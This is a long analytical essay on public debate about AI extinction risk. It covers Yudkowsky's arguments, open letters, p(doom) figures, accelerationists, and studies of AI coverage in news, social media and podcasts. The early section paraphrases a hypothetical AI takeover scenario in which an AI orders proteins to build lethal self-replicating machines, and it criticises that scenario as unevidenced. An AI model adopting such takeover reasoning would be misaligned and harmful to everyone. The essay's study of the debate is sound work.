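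Yudkowsky next repeated his "foom" argument that a self-improving system would quickly get far ahead of everything else. *Bankless* invited Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008, to reply in the episode *We're Not Going to Die*. Hanson again disputed the claim, and also questioned why such a system would become an agent acting in its own interest.

The third step was that nobody knows how to choose what such a system will want. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, yet people use condoms and like ice cream. In the same way, he argued, a mind trained towards a goal may not end up wanting that goal. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied at length on LessWrong that March. He thought evolution was a poor guide because it could shape only genes, and people learn most of what they value during their own lives. Developers,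 by contrast, control what a model learns from and can correct it during training. Pope's objection weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that developers' control is good enough.

Adams asked why a machine with strange goals would bother to kill anyone. Yudkowsky replied that it would be indifferent, and that "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". He compared facing such a machine to playing Stockfish, which you can expect to win even though you can't predict its moves. Adams also suggested that the machine might mostly ignore people, as people ignore ants. Yudkowsky answered that minds kinder than any human are possible but nobody knows how to build one. This answer doesn't quite settle the point about ants, since a system with even slight regard for humans might leave them the Earth if there was plenty of matter elsewhere. His argument holds only if the machine has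 no regard for humans, or regard too distorted to help them.

Yudkowsky then described how an AI might kill everyone. It emails instructions to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then pays someone to mix the proteins when they arrive. The mixture forms microscopic machines that multiply in the air until everyone "falls over dead in the same second". Many listeners remembered this part best, and it is the easiest to attack, because nobody has built such machines and he gave no evidence that a design would work without testing. He offered the plan only as a minimum, because it was one he could think of himself. The argument would still hold with a slower method, but people would have more time to notice and respond.

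Finally, he said, there would be no second try. AI researchers in the 1950s had thought that ten people could make real progress on language in a summer, and it took about 70 years of failure to get to ChatGPT. He thought alignment could also be solved with 50 years and unlimited retries, but the first serious failure would kill the people meant to learn from it. The obvious reply is that laboratories constantly fail with weaker systems and fix what went wrong. The argument depends on this step, the sixth, more than on any other. If lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, developers can also learn to control a system's goals, and the third step fails too.

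### Three weeks in March

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, spoke to a small audience before reaching a larger one. Many people knew them from *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix film about social media. On 9 March 2023 they spoke to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*, a repost of the talk's description. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them. They began by asking the audience to imagine a phone call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944, saying that the world was about to change and that the people in charge were being reckless.

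Most of Harris and Raskin's talk *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) was about competition between companies, so a listener could accept it without believing in a superintelligence. Television quickly took up that part. About four months after ChatGPT's launch, Lester Holt interviewed the pair for an American news series, and in a transcript posted under the title *Video Link*, Harris describes a "race to recklessness". The recording of the talk went up on YouTube on 5 April and has since had 3.6 million views, according to the Center for Humane Technology's page *The AI Dilemma*. The center, which also asks for donations on the page, credits the talk with bringing the phrase "the AI race" into mainstream conversation, but it gives no evidence, and people had used the phrase for years.

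On 29 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on its website asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The institute's newsletter had just over 25,000 subscribers, but newspapers and magazines brought the letter to a wider audience, and their coverage led with the signers. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) appeared in *Fortune* before seven that morning, New York time. Forum writers had been making the underlying argument for two decades, but the letter gave editors an event to report, a specific demand and famous names.

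Reporters also covered the open letter's backers, signers and critics. In *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, published the same day, Hendrix (2023) pointed out that Musk funded and advised the institute behind the letter. The list of signers grew past 30,000 names, but some prominent ones were fake and some real signers backed away, according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of one of the papers the letter cited, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. In a statement from DAIR (2023), a research institute critical of the AI industry, she and her co-authors called talk of apocalypse a distraction from existing harms.

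Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, and he explained his refusal in a TIME article the same day. He had expected little from the article, but he said on another podcast that week that friends kept telling him people outside technology were more receptive than he assumed. He wrote that when such people first heard about the danger, they tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most of what people can do).

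Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, a falling limit on the computing power anyone may use, and tracking of every advanced chip sold. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Critics said he had proposed nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, he replied that he had meant conventional strikes, carried out even if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate. The article did not propose nuclear strikes, but bombing a nuclear power's territory could start a nuclear war even if the first strike is conventional, so his correction doesn't answer the objection. Some of the sharpest criticism came from his own side. A reader on the effective altruism forum wrote that the community should now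 take seriously its own warnings against extreme acts justified by their expected results.

Business Insider reported the article as news, and on 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at a White House press briefing. He first asked Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signers wanted. He then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and the reporters laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy said. She answered that the government had "a comprehensive process in place". The transcript is in *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), and *The Independent* covered the exchange in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023).

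Doocy then asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Yudkowsky had written in the article that none of the danger depended on whether AI was conscious. Less than six weeks after the *Bankless* interview, Doocy had put Yudkowsky's conclusion to a presidential spokeswoman, but he had substituted the plot of a film for the reasoning behind it.

### Hinton and a 22-word statement

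Geoffrey Hinton's warning started in a newspaper. Hinton had helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and journalists often called him its "godfather". On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* published an interview by Cade Metz, the reporter who had written about Slate Star Codex, in which Hinton said he had left Google and now feared that AI could surpass people much sooner than he used to think. Hinton corrected the newspaper on Twitter the same day, saying he had left so that he could speak freely about the dangers, not to criticise Google, which he thought had acted responsibly.

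Other outlets repeated the warning less carefully. *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, a review in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, cited a headline about the "Godfather of AI" saying that AI could kill humans as an example of alarmist coverage. The headline fairly summarized one thing Hinton believed. It was probably influential because Hinton had won computing's highest prize and had changed his mind. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, had held the same view for 20 years.

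The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, posted its statement on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people initially signed it, including Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Newspapers and broadcasters in many countries reported it that day.

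The March letter had asked those companies for a pause, and their leaders had not signed it. The May sentence asked for no specific action and gave no date or likely cause, so people could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%, and could go on building larger systems. The leaders' signatures made it hard for journalists to dismiss extinction as a fringe worry, though sceptics could ask why they would sell a product they had just compared to nuclear war.

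### p(doom) becomes a public number

Readers of LessWrong had used "p(doom)" half-jokingly among themselves before reporters began to ask for it. By December 2023, Kevin Roose was explaining the term to readers of *The New York Times*. Lina Khan, who then headed the Federal Trade Commission, gave hers as 15% on *Hard Fork*. A number fits in a headline more easily than an argument with six premises, and it lets an audience rank experts who have never debated each other. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has given 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, puts the figure at effectively zero.

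The most repeated statistic of early 2023 was that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. Harris and Raskin opened their talk with it. It came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences. Of the 738 who replied (17%), 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run result of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

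Sundin objected in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that the claim was untrue, and complained that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had repeated it. The talk did present half of those who replied as half of all researchers. Mitchell, who ignored an invitation to a later survey in the series, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and people who want to be heard.

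The choice of summary matters as much as the choice of people. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the median answer was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, since respondents tend to give round numbers. A speaker could therefore accurately say either that the typical researcher's estimate was 5% or that nearly half gave 10% or more. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four differently worded questions got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers that year gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Harris and Raskin's audience would not have guessed that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

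A single person's p(doom) is harder to interpret, because the speaker seldom specifies a period, an outcome or any conditions. Suppose Ann means a 10% chance within ten years, or about 1% a year, and Ben means 10% within a century, or about 0.1% a year. If Ann's yearly risk stayed constant for a century, her total would be 65%.

The estimates also refer to different outcomes. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. That could include a world dictatorship that kills no one, so Amodei may be no more worried about extinction than Hinton is.

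The least visible difference between estimates is in what they assume. One person may think there is a 20% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this century and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. Another may be certain that someone will build one and put the risk at 10%. Both will give 10% as their overall estimate, but the first has a strong reason to try to stop superintelligence from being built, while the second may prefer to spend money on alignment. Some people also assume that governments will act, while others estimate the risk if nobody does anything.

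Long arguments also widen the range of people's estimates, because small differences in confidence at each step compound. A *Bankless* listener who gave each of Yudkowsky's six steps an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion a 26% chance, while one who gave each step 95% would give it 74%. Yudkowsky would object to multiplying the probabilities, because he thinks several of the steps are true or false together.

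### The accelerationist reply

Accelerationists answered mostly on X, in short posts and jokes. Their movement called itself "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism, and supporters added "e/acc" to their display names. It had started in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts. In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that the best-known account, "Beff Jezos", belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Supporters called their opponents "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists.

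Their basic claim was that growth is good and intelligence drives it. Verdon and others based this on physics, arguing that life spreads by finding better ways to capture and use energy, that civilisation continues the process, and that AI is its next stage. They thought markets and open competition would steer AI better than any committee, because nobody knows enough to plan it. They saw stagnation as the real danger to humanity. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarises their position as the view that the benefits of solving global problems outweigh the risks, which supporters consider minimal.

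The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the movement's most widely read texts. In a June 2023 essay, he argued that AI has no wish to kill anyone because it is not alive and did not evolve by fighting for survival. In a manifesto that October, he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he compared to murder. The June essay does not answer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could kill people without wishing to, simply by pursuing a goal that takes no account of them.

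Rough arithmetic shows why people who disagree about the risk of extinction also disagree about delaying AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% can easily believe that a year of research would achieve that, but someone who puts it near zero can't, and will regard the delay as purely harmful.

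Accelerationists also argued that licences and pauses would leave the most powerful technology in history to a few companies and governments, while releasing models openly would let many systems check one another. This argument works even for people who take extinction seriously. Whether open release is safer depends on the old dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether one system could pull far ahead, because its rivals couldn't then restrain it. Nobody seems to have counted how many people held these views, and suffixes on display names are weak evidence because some people may have added them to express a philosophy and others to joke about pessimists.

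### What most posts and articles were about

Most people tweeting about ChatGPT weren't taking part in the extinction debate. Koonchanok and colleagues used software to classify 314,645 tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT, posted between 5 December 2022 and 10 June 2023, as neutral (46%), positive (35%) or negative (19%). The negative share fell from 22% in December to 14% in June, a period that included the letter, Hinton's interview and the one-sentence statement. The most common subjects were education, Google's rival chatbot Bard, search engines, OpenAI, marketing and cybersecurity. Extinction was not among the leading topics in any month.

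Miyazaki and colleagues also found a generally positive mood, though the tweets they studied end three days before the open letter. People who shared playful conversations with ChatGPT tended to be cheerful about it. Illustrators were the clear exception, mainly because they thought it unethical that companies had trained image generators on artists' work. Among tweets about AI in general, those connected with cryptocurrency grew fastest after ChatGPT's release and were some of the happiest. This makes it less surprising that the year's first big interview on extinction was on a crypto podcast.

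Both studies measure tone, and a cheerful tweet about a chatbot's poem doesn't show what the person who wrote it thinks about the next 50 years of AI. People who add a product's name as a hashtag may also like the product more than most people do.

After ChatGPT's release, news sites published more articles about AI and more often presented it as a danger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and after the release, drawn from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Language about warning became up to three times as common in sentences that mentioned AI. Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the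 other found a similar rise.

Much of that change came from particular misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and extinction does not explain most of it. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to about 30% of the danger-related sample, and the podcasts and letters of that spring may have contributed to this increase. The articles run only to 31 May, the day after the one-sentence statement, so they miss nearly all coverage of the statement.

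In an article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Fabrizio Gilardi, Anita Gohdes and three colleagues examined news coverage from 2023. According to the Hertie School, where Gohdes teaches, they found that 46% of articles about generative AI were negative and that positive coverage had declined. They identified four narratives. The first was a warning about systems beyond human control, and the second, accelerationist narrative was a call for faster development. The third was about immediate harms such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access, and the fourth was a call for rules that address both existing and extreme risks. None of the four included the view that AI is overhyped. The researchers suggested that commercial, political or other interests might lie behind any of these narratives, and that if one became dominant, research funding and laws could shift towards its concerns.

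## 2022 to 2026: how news, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit differ in what they say about AI

The 2023 studies of Twitter found mostly positive posts about ChatGPT, while the studies of news sites found increasing discussion of danger. Because the researchers measured the two differently, these findings don't show whether news sites were more negative than Twitter.

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how five channels described the use in health of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, from December 2022 to December 2024. The channels were American news outlets, press releases about research, YouTube, TikTok, and Reddit, a site where people post in themed forums called subreddits.

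### Health on five channels

The researchers began with 62,783 items in English that contained at least one health word and at least one term such as "ChatGPT". Many were irrelevant, such as complaints about people "abusing" ChatGPT to write essays, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check every item and filter out those that didn't discuss using language models for health. That left 21,773 items, more than half of them from Reddit. In a sample of 100, the model's classifications mostly matched those of human readers.

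Software that counts emotional words gave each item a tone score from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), with 50 as neutral. A second program classified each item by whether it described a particular case, such as one person's use of a chatbot, and whether it put the subject in a wider social or political context. An item could do both or neither. GPT-4o-mini recorded which of four kinds of risk each item mentioned, and whether it explained that a language model generates text from probabilities rather than looking up answers.

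| Channel | Items | Median length (words) | Gave wider social context | Explained how the models work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | 31.5% | Under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | 12.7% | Under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 6.2% | 1.1% |

News was the most negative channel, though its average tone was close to neutral. YouTube and TikTok were the most positive, and Reddit varied most. Subject matter could explain part of the gap, since an article about cancer may score lower than a video about recipes even if both praise the AI. But press releases covered much the same clinical topics as news and still scored higher.

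Speakers on YouTube and TikTok also sounded surer of themselves, using more words like "never" and "definitely" and fewer like "maybe". In one example, a speaker praised chatbots as doctors you can always trust.

News and YouTube mentioned risks about equally often. Harm to the quality of information, usually invented facts, bias or deepfakes, came up in 78.9% of news items and 76.1% of YouTube videos. Harm to individuals, such as lost jobs or relying too much on a chatbot, came up in 61.5% and 61.9%. TikTok and Reddit mentioned risks least. Only 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts mentioned that AI could damage the human side of care.

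TikTok and Reddit had the most discussion of confiding in chatbots. Therapy or similar support came up in 26.5% of TikTok videos and 30.7% of Reddit posts, and companionship in more than a fifth of each. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) examined 5,126 posts about using AI for emotional support from 47 mental health subreddits. In 3,605 of them, people described having used AI this way, and the rest were from people considering it.

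Length explains some of these differences. Suppose every 300-word stretch of text, on any channel, had a 20% chance of mentioning a risk. Then 20% of 300-word posts would mention one, compared with 49% of 900-word articles and 91% of 3,300-word transcripts. TikTok and Reddit would seem to cover risk less than YouTube, even though the rate per word was the same on all three. News articles are much shorter than YouTube videos but were as likely to mention a risk, so journalists probably did fit in more about risk per word.

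### Is social media more alarmist than the press?

Zhou and colleagues found that, in discussions of AI in health, risks came up least on the two channels dominated by ordinary users, and content on the two video platforms, YouTube and TikTok, was the most enthusiastic. This contradicts the common assumption that social media is always more alarmist about AI than the news. Anyone who still holds that view in general has to explain why it fails on a subject where mistakes can injure people. On this evidence, a better complaint about TikTok would be that its content is too reassuring.

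We can't tell from the study whether the same holds for extinction. A video arguing that a superintelligence will kill everyone would have been collected only if it contained a health word, and the filter should then have removed it because it didn't discuss health uses. The list of risks came from earlier work on health information and didn't include human extinction. The risk labels were also only fairly reliable. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well software catches real cases while avoiding false ones.

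The press may look more measured than it is because the researchers removed fringe news sites that lacked normal editorial standards but made no similar cut to YouTube or TikTok. They also lost all TikTok videos after 18 August 2024 because of a technical fault, and left out replies on Reddit. Podcasts are included only if somebody posted them on YouTube.

Hospitals, universities and television stations also post on YouTube, so the 31.0% who explained how the models work were not all independent commentators. Tina Law, a sociologist at UC Davis, is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025. According to the university, her early look at it found explainers made by Google and other AI companies, and some videos made entirely by AI.

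Finally, the study counted every item once, however many people saw it. One YouTube video titled "AI says why it will kill us all. Experts agree" has 1.6 million views, while a hundred cheerful TikTok videos with 200 views each would have 20,000 in total. Counted the study's way, 99% of these videos would be cheerful, even though the frightening one had nearly all the views.

### Which dangers the news covers

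Two studies by the same team show how much attention extinction and other dangers received in the news. The first, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), collected English-language articles published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. The team could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles it found, because the rest were no longer online or required payment or sign-up. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, identified 12,385 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and sorted the effects into seven categories. It scored 0.90 on the same 0-to-1 scale. An article could fall into more than one category.

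Social, economic and environmental harms, such as inequality and lost work, appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share of articles covering deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. The least covered category everywhere was people relying too much on AI or losing control of their own decisions, which appeared in 9.3% of all the articles.

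The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, an independent website. Right-leaning outlets reported misuse in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets also wrote more about discrimination and toxic content (36.1% vs. 24.9%) and less about social, economic and environmental harm (25.7% vs. 36.7%).

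That is surprising because left-leaning British papers wrote more about bias in 2018. The change is partly because the two sides now mean different things by bias, so two readers who say the news warned them about biased AI may have read about very different problems. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a face-recognition error.

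The examples were similarly split on safety. Left-leaning ones were about systems that fail or have weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones were about AI causing mass harm or wiping out humanity. However, these contrasts are between selected passages, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles (5.8%) came from right-leaning outlets.

The team's other study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found that 7.24% of 16,312 articles from 27 countries mentioned an existential risk, which included loss of control over AI and conflict between its aims and human interests. Societal harms, mainly economic damage and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and harms to legal rights in 32.9%. Environmental harm was the least mentioned of the six categories, at 1.86%.

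The 7.24% is a share of the articles that reported some negative effect. Of all 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers downloaded, about 3% mentioned existential risk, in a period that included the open letters of 2023. There were many articles about jobs, fakes and privacy for each one about the end of humanity.

Right-leaning outlets again mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). This adds little to the first study's finding, because both drew on the same news database over the same months. The software was also much weaker at sorting these categories, scoring 0.60 overall. The researchers kept only the six categories in which it caught at least 70% of real cases, and accepted that it would still misclassify some articles, so a difference of about two percentage points is weak evidence.

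### Newspapers, Twitter and the people who build AI

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) compared how newspapers and social media discuss AI in general. They used 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and 1,391,195 tweets from verified Twitter accounts up to 20 April 2023, when they lost access to the data. Software grouped words that people used in similar ways into topics, and the researchers read the texts most typical of each.

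Newspapers wrote more about the parts and products of AI, such as smart speakers, while Twitter users wrote more about social issues, such as European law. One Twitter topic included the terms "singularity", "destroy" and "wipe out". A newspaper topic on campaigns against catastrophe included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons".

On this evidence, a person following AI on Twitter would have seen more argument about its effects on society, while a newspaper reader would have seen more about gadgets. But the search terms included "chatbot" and "autonomous vehicle", so product reviews counted as AI coverage. Verified accounts in those years often belonged to journalists, companies and news organisations, which makes the two groups harder to separate. The tweets also stop before Geoffrey Hinton's warning and the one-sentence statement on extinction, while the newspaper articles continue for another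 year.

The researchers also interviewed 44 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 taking part both times. When asked about right and wrong, they tended to talk about AI's benefits or its dangers, but seldom both. Some didn't want to have the conversation at all. Sergio, interviewed in 2023, said of words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

These interviews also bear on the two-step flow, the idea that well-informed people pass on what they learn. People who work on AI are an obvious source of ideas about it for their families, but those interviewed often simplified their work so much that their relatives could have learned nothing about AI's risks or benefits from the description. Meera, another participant, had told relatives "I just sell data", and Deepak's family knew only that the job had something to do with software.

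Anthis and colleagues argue that public warnings can lose their point in a similar way. When someone says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it, investors may hear only the first half and put in more money. Their example is a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start the company. This is only Altman's account, and he may have been teasing. The researchers also say plainly that they did not measure effects of this kind. Still, the example gives some reason to doubt that spreading a warning always reduces the danger.

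### What Spanish-language YouTubers say AI is

YouTube looks less informative in a study from Spain. Padilla (2026), in *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries*, started with 60,603 videos from 2023 and 2024 that matched a search for artificial intelligence. Of these, 36,662 were in Spanish and 514 asked in the title what AI is. Padilla analysed the transcripts of the 31 that had more than 10,000 views.

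Nearly all the channels compared AI to a person, describing it as something that thinks, learns and decides. Only a mathematics channel described it as a set of mathematical methods. Hardly any explained how the technology works, beyond saying, for example, that neural networks "imitate brain function".

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the 31.0% that Zhou and colleagues found, because the two studies set different standards and sampled different videos. Zhou and colleagues checked whether a video mentioned how the models produce text, and their YouTube sample included many long lectures and tutorials. Padilla looked at popular introductions and judged the quality of the explanation. A viewer who searches for a lecture on language models will probably learn how they work, but one who clicks on a popular video called "What is AI?" may not.

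Six of the 31 videos, about a fifth, raised the possibility of a machine uprising in which AI takes control of nuclear weapons and deliberately destroys humanity. That is a large share for videos meant as introductions, and Padilla calls alarmist stories "particularly prevalent", but most of the sample didn't mention an uprising. The creators were also hopeful about work, expecting AI to take over dull tasks and leave people with more interesting ones.

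The six videos also show how the extinction argument can change as it spreads. In the versions that Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom developed, AI doesn't need to hate people or be self-aware to kill them. In the Spanish videos, the "singularity" is the moment when AI becomes conscious, and the machines kill people because they consider them inferior or a problem. Padilla suspects that creators copy and slightly alter one another's explanations, which would account for the changes, though the study didn't trace who had copied whom.

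### Reddit's AI communities and Weibo

Posters on Reddit's AI forums mostly judge AI as a product. In *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) collected 230,576 posts made between November 2022 and June 2025 in 39 subreddits about AI and technology. Groups of five paid readers labelled 2,690 of the posts as showing trust, distrust, both or neither, and the researchers used those labels to build software to classify the rest. Trust was slightly more common than distrust throughout, with shifts around major model releases.

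People wrote mainly about whether the systems worked. A typical distrustful post complained that GPT-4 had suddenly stopped following instructions. Personal experience was the most common reason for both trust and distrust, ahead of news reports, experts and discussions on social media. This suggests that any commentator's influence is limited, since people who use a chatbot every day have their own evidence. But they can't learn from daily use whether a future system will escape human control, so they still depend on others for that.

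The labels deserve some caution, because the readers often disagreed. Only a quarter of the posts the researchers kept had a unanimous label.

Enthusiasts can also be more critical than other users. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit's reactions to 35 model releases. In the two subreddits devoted to Anthropic and its model Claude, 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative, compared with under 30% elsewhere. Perhaps people who rely on a product notice more of its faults. Negative posts about AI are often customer complaints, so counting them as fear of AI would overstate that fear.

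Online discussion can also make dangers seem larger. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes posts that list one consequence after another, from chatbots that "kill traditional websites" to a future in which nobody can agree on historical facts. According to the study, this repetition and listing make the danger feel greater than any single incident would, though this is an interpretation of the posts and their effect on readers was not tested. The interpretation is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because a site where most posts ignore risk can still have threads that are almost entirely about it.

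*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) analysed 595,403 posts from January 2023 to September 2024 on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Over that period, users talked less about work and productivity and more about education and emotional interaction with AI. The growing interest in emotional interaction resembles the discussion of companionship on TikTok and Reddit.

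Attitudes on Weibo showed no systematic change, whereas the English-language health items became more positive. The results may differ because Lai and colleagues adjusted the Weibo data for changes in who was posting and what about. Without that adjustment, the average tone can rise even if nobody changes their mind, because cheerful subjects take up a larger share of the posts. This could explain the rise in the health study. Weibo also removes posts under Chinese censorship rules, so the remaining ones may not show everything that users wanted to say.

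### Depth, sourcing, accuracy, corrections and speed

Depth is the best-measured quality, and no channel leads on every measure of it. News most often puts AI in its social context, and YouTube most often explains how it works. TikTok and Reddit do little of either, although a 228-word video has little room to do so. These measures count only whether something appears, so a passing remark about risk in the last paragraph of an article counts the same as an article devoted to it.

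The Reuters Institute counted the industry voices in British AI news in 2018, but none of the channel studies here did the same for creators, so it isn't clear whether creators depend on companies more or less than reporters do. Law plans to examine whom YouTube videos treat as experts. She told UC Davis that the companies that make much of the public material about AI also have an interest in how governments regulate it, which worries her.

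Neither Padilla nor Zhou and colleagues checked whether claims about AI were accurate. Padilla thought it impossible to mark the videos' definitions of AI right or wrong when experts disagree about what AI is, but makes the usual, reasonable argument that newspapers have editors and fact-checkers and YouTubers don't. Zhou and colleagues recorded whether an item mentioned a risk, not whether it described the risk correctly. They found that YouTube and TikTok speakers sound more certain, which is a reason to check those speakers' claims but doesn't show that they are wrong more often.

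Comparisons of how these platforms handle corrections also rest on argument so far, not measurement. A newspaper can amend an article and add a note, though people who read the first version may never see it. A YouTuber can't replace a published video at the same address, and usually has to cut the mistake out, add a note or take the video down. On Reddit, anyone can post a correction directly underneath. Such replies may be the site's best protection against error, and researchers who leave them out can't detect that protection.

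Independent commentators should be faster than reporters because they need nobody's approval to publish, as with Hinton's same-day correction of *The New York Times*. But reporters can be quick too, as *Fortune* was with the open letter. The Reddit studies found that opinion shifted around the time of new releases, but they didn't compare the timing of posts with that of news reports.

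## 2018 to 2026: long interview podcasts and what their guests argue

Many AI researchers and company heads have explained their views at greatest length in podcast interviews. The studies of news, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit counted a three-hour interview as one transcript among thousands, if they included it at all.

Long-form podcasters publish nearly the whole conversation, whereas news reporters usually ask particular questions, keep a few sentences of the answers and ask someone on the other side to respond. In September 2026 Joe Rogan told the physicist Carlo Rovelli on *The Joe Rogan Experience* that he had a "crazy hope" of handing government work to AI, including relations with other countries, because humans had done it so badly. He also called AI taking over the world horrifying. *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars* (Scribner, 2026) reported this for Axios in a few hundred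 words, leaving out most of the conversation that led to Rogan's remark. It included a reply that Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, had given to Fox News Digital. Kremer said AI had no conscience and did not answer to the American people, so decisions about war had to stay with humans. People who only heard the episode would have missed her objection.

### The shows and their audiences

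Stern (2026) reported in *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed* that Rogan's show was Spotify's most popular podcast worldwide for the seventh year running. *The Diary of a CEO*, hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, came second worldwide and sixth in the United States. On Apple's American chart, Rogan fell from first to third, behind a true-crime show and *The Daily* from *The New York Times*, according to *Joe Rogan Dethroned as Apple Podcasts Reveals Most Popular Podcasts of 2026* (Stern, 2026). The charts give ranks without listener numbers and cover a full year of episodes, including those with comedians, athletes and health advice, so they don't show how many people heard the episodes about AI.

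Rogan interviewed Sam Altman in 2023, and Bartlett interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in June 2025. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist with a p(doom) of 99%, appeared with Lex Fridman in 2024, Rogan in July 2025 and Bartlett that September. Someone who follows all three shows may therefore mistake one man's view for a conclusion that several sources reached independently.

Fridman, a research scientist at MIT, has interviewed AI researchers since 2018, along with presidents, historians and musicians. CreatorDB's statistics page *Lex Fridman* (2026) listed 5.08 million subscribers to his YouTube channel on 1 December 2026. A year earlier, the *Columbia Journalism Review* profile *The Idiot* (2025) reported that he had close to five million, more than *The Washington Post*. The comparison favors Fridman because following a YouTube channel is free.

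Lex Fridman's AI episodes can be very technical. In *State of AI 2026 with Sebastian Raschka, Nathan Lambert, and Lex Fridman*, Raschka describes a four-and-a-half-hour conversation about how companies train language models, which models they release openly, and when AI might match humans. Fridman also interviews people who sell the technology. The podcast directory Rephonic lists Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as the guest on episode 494.

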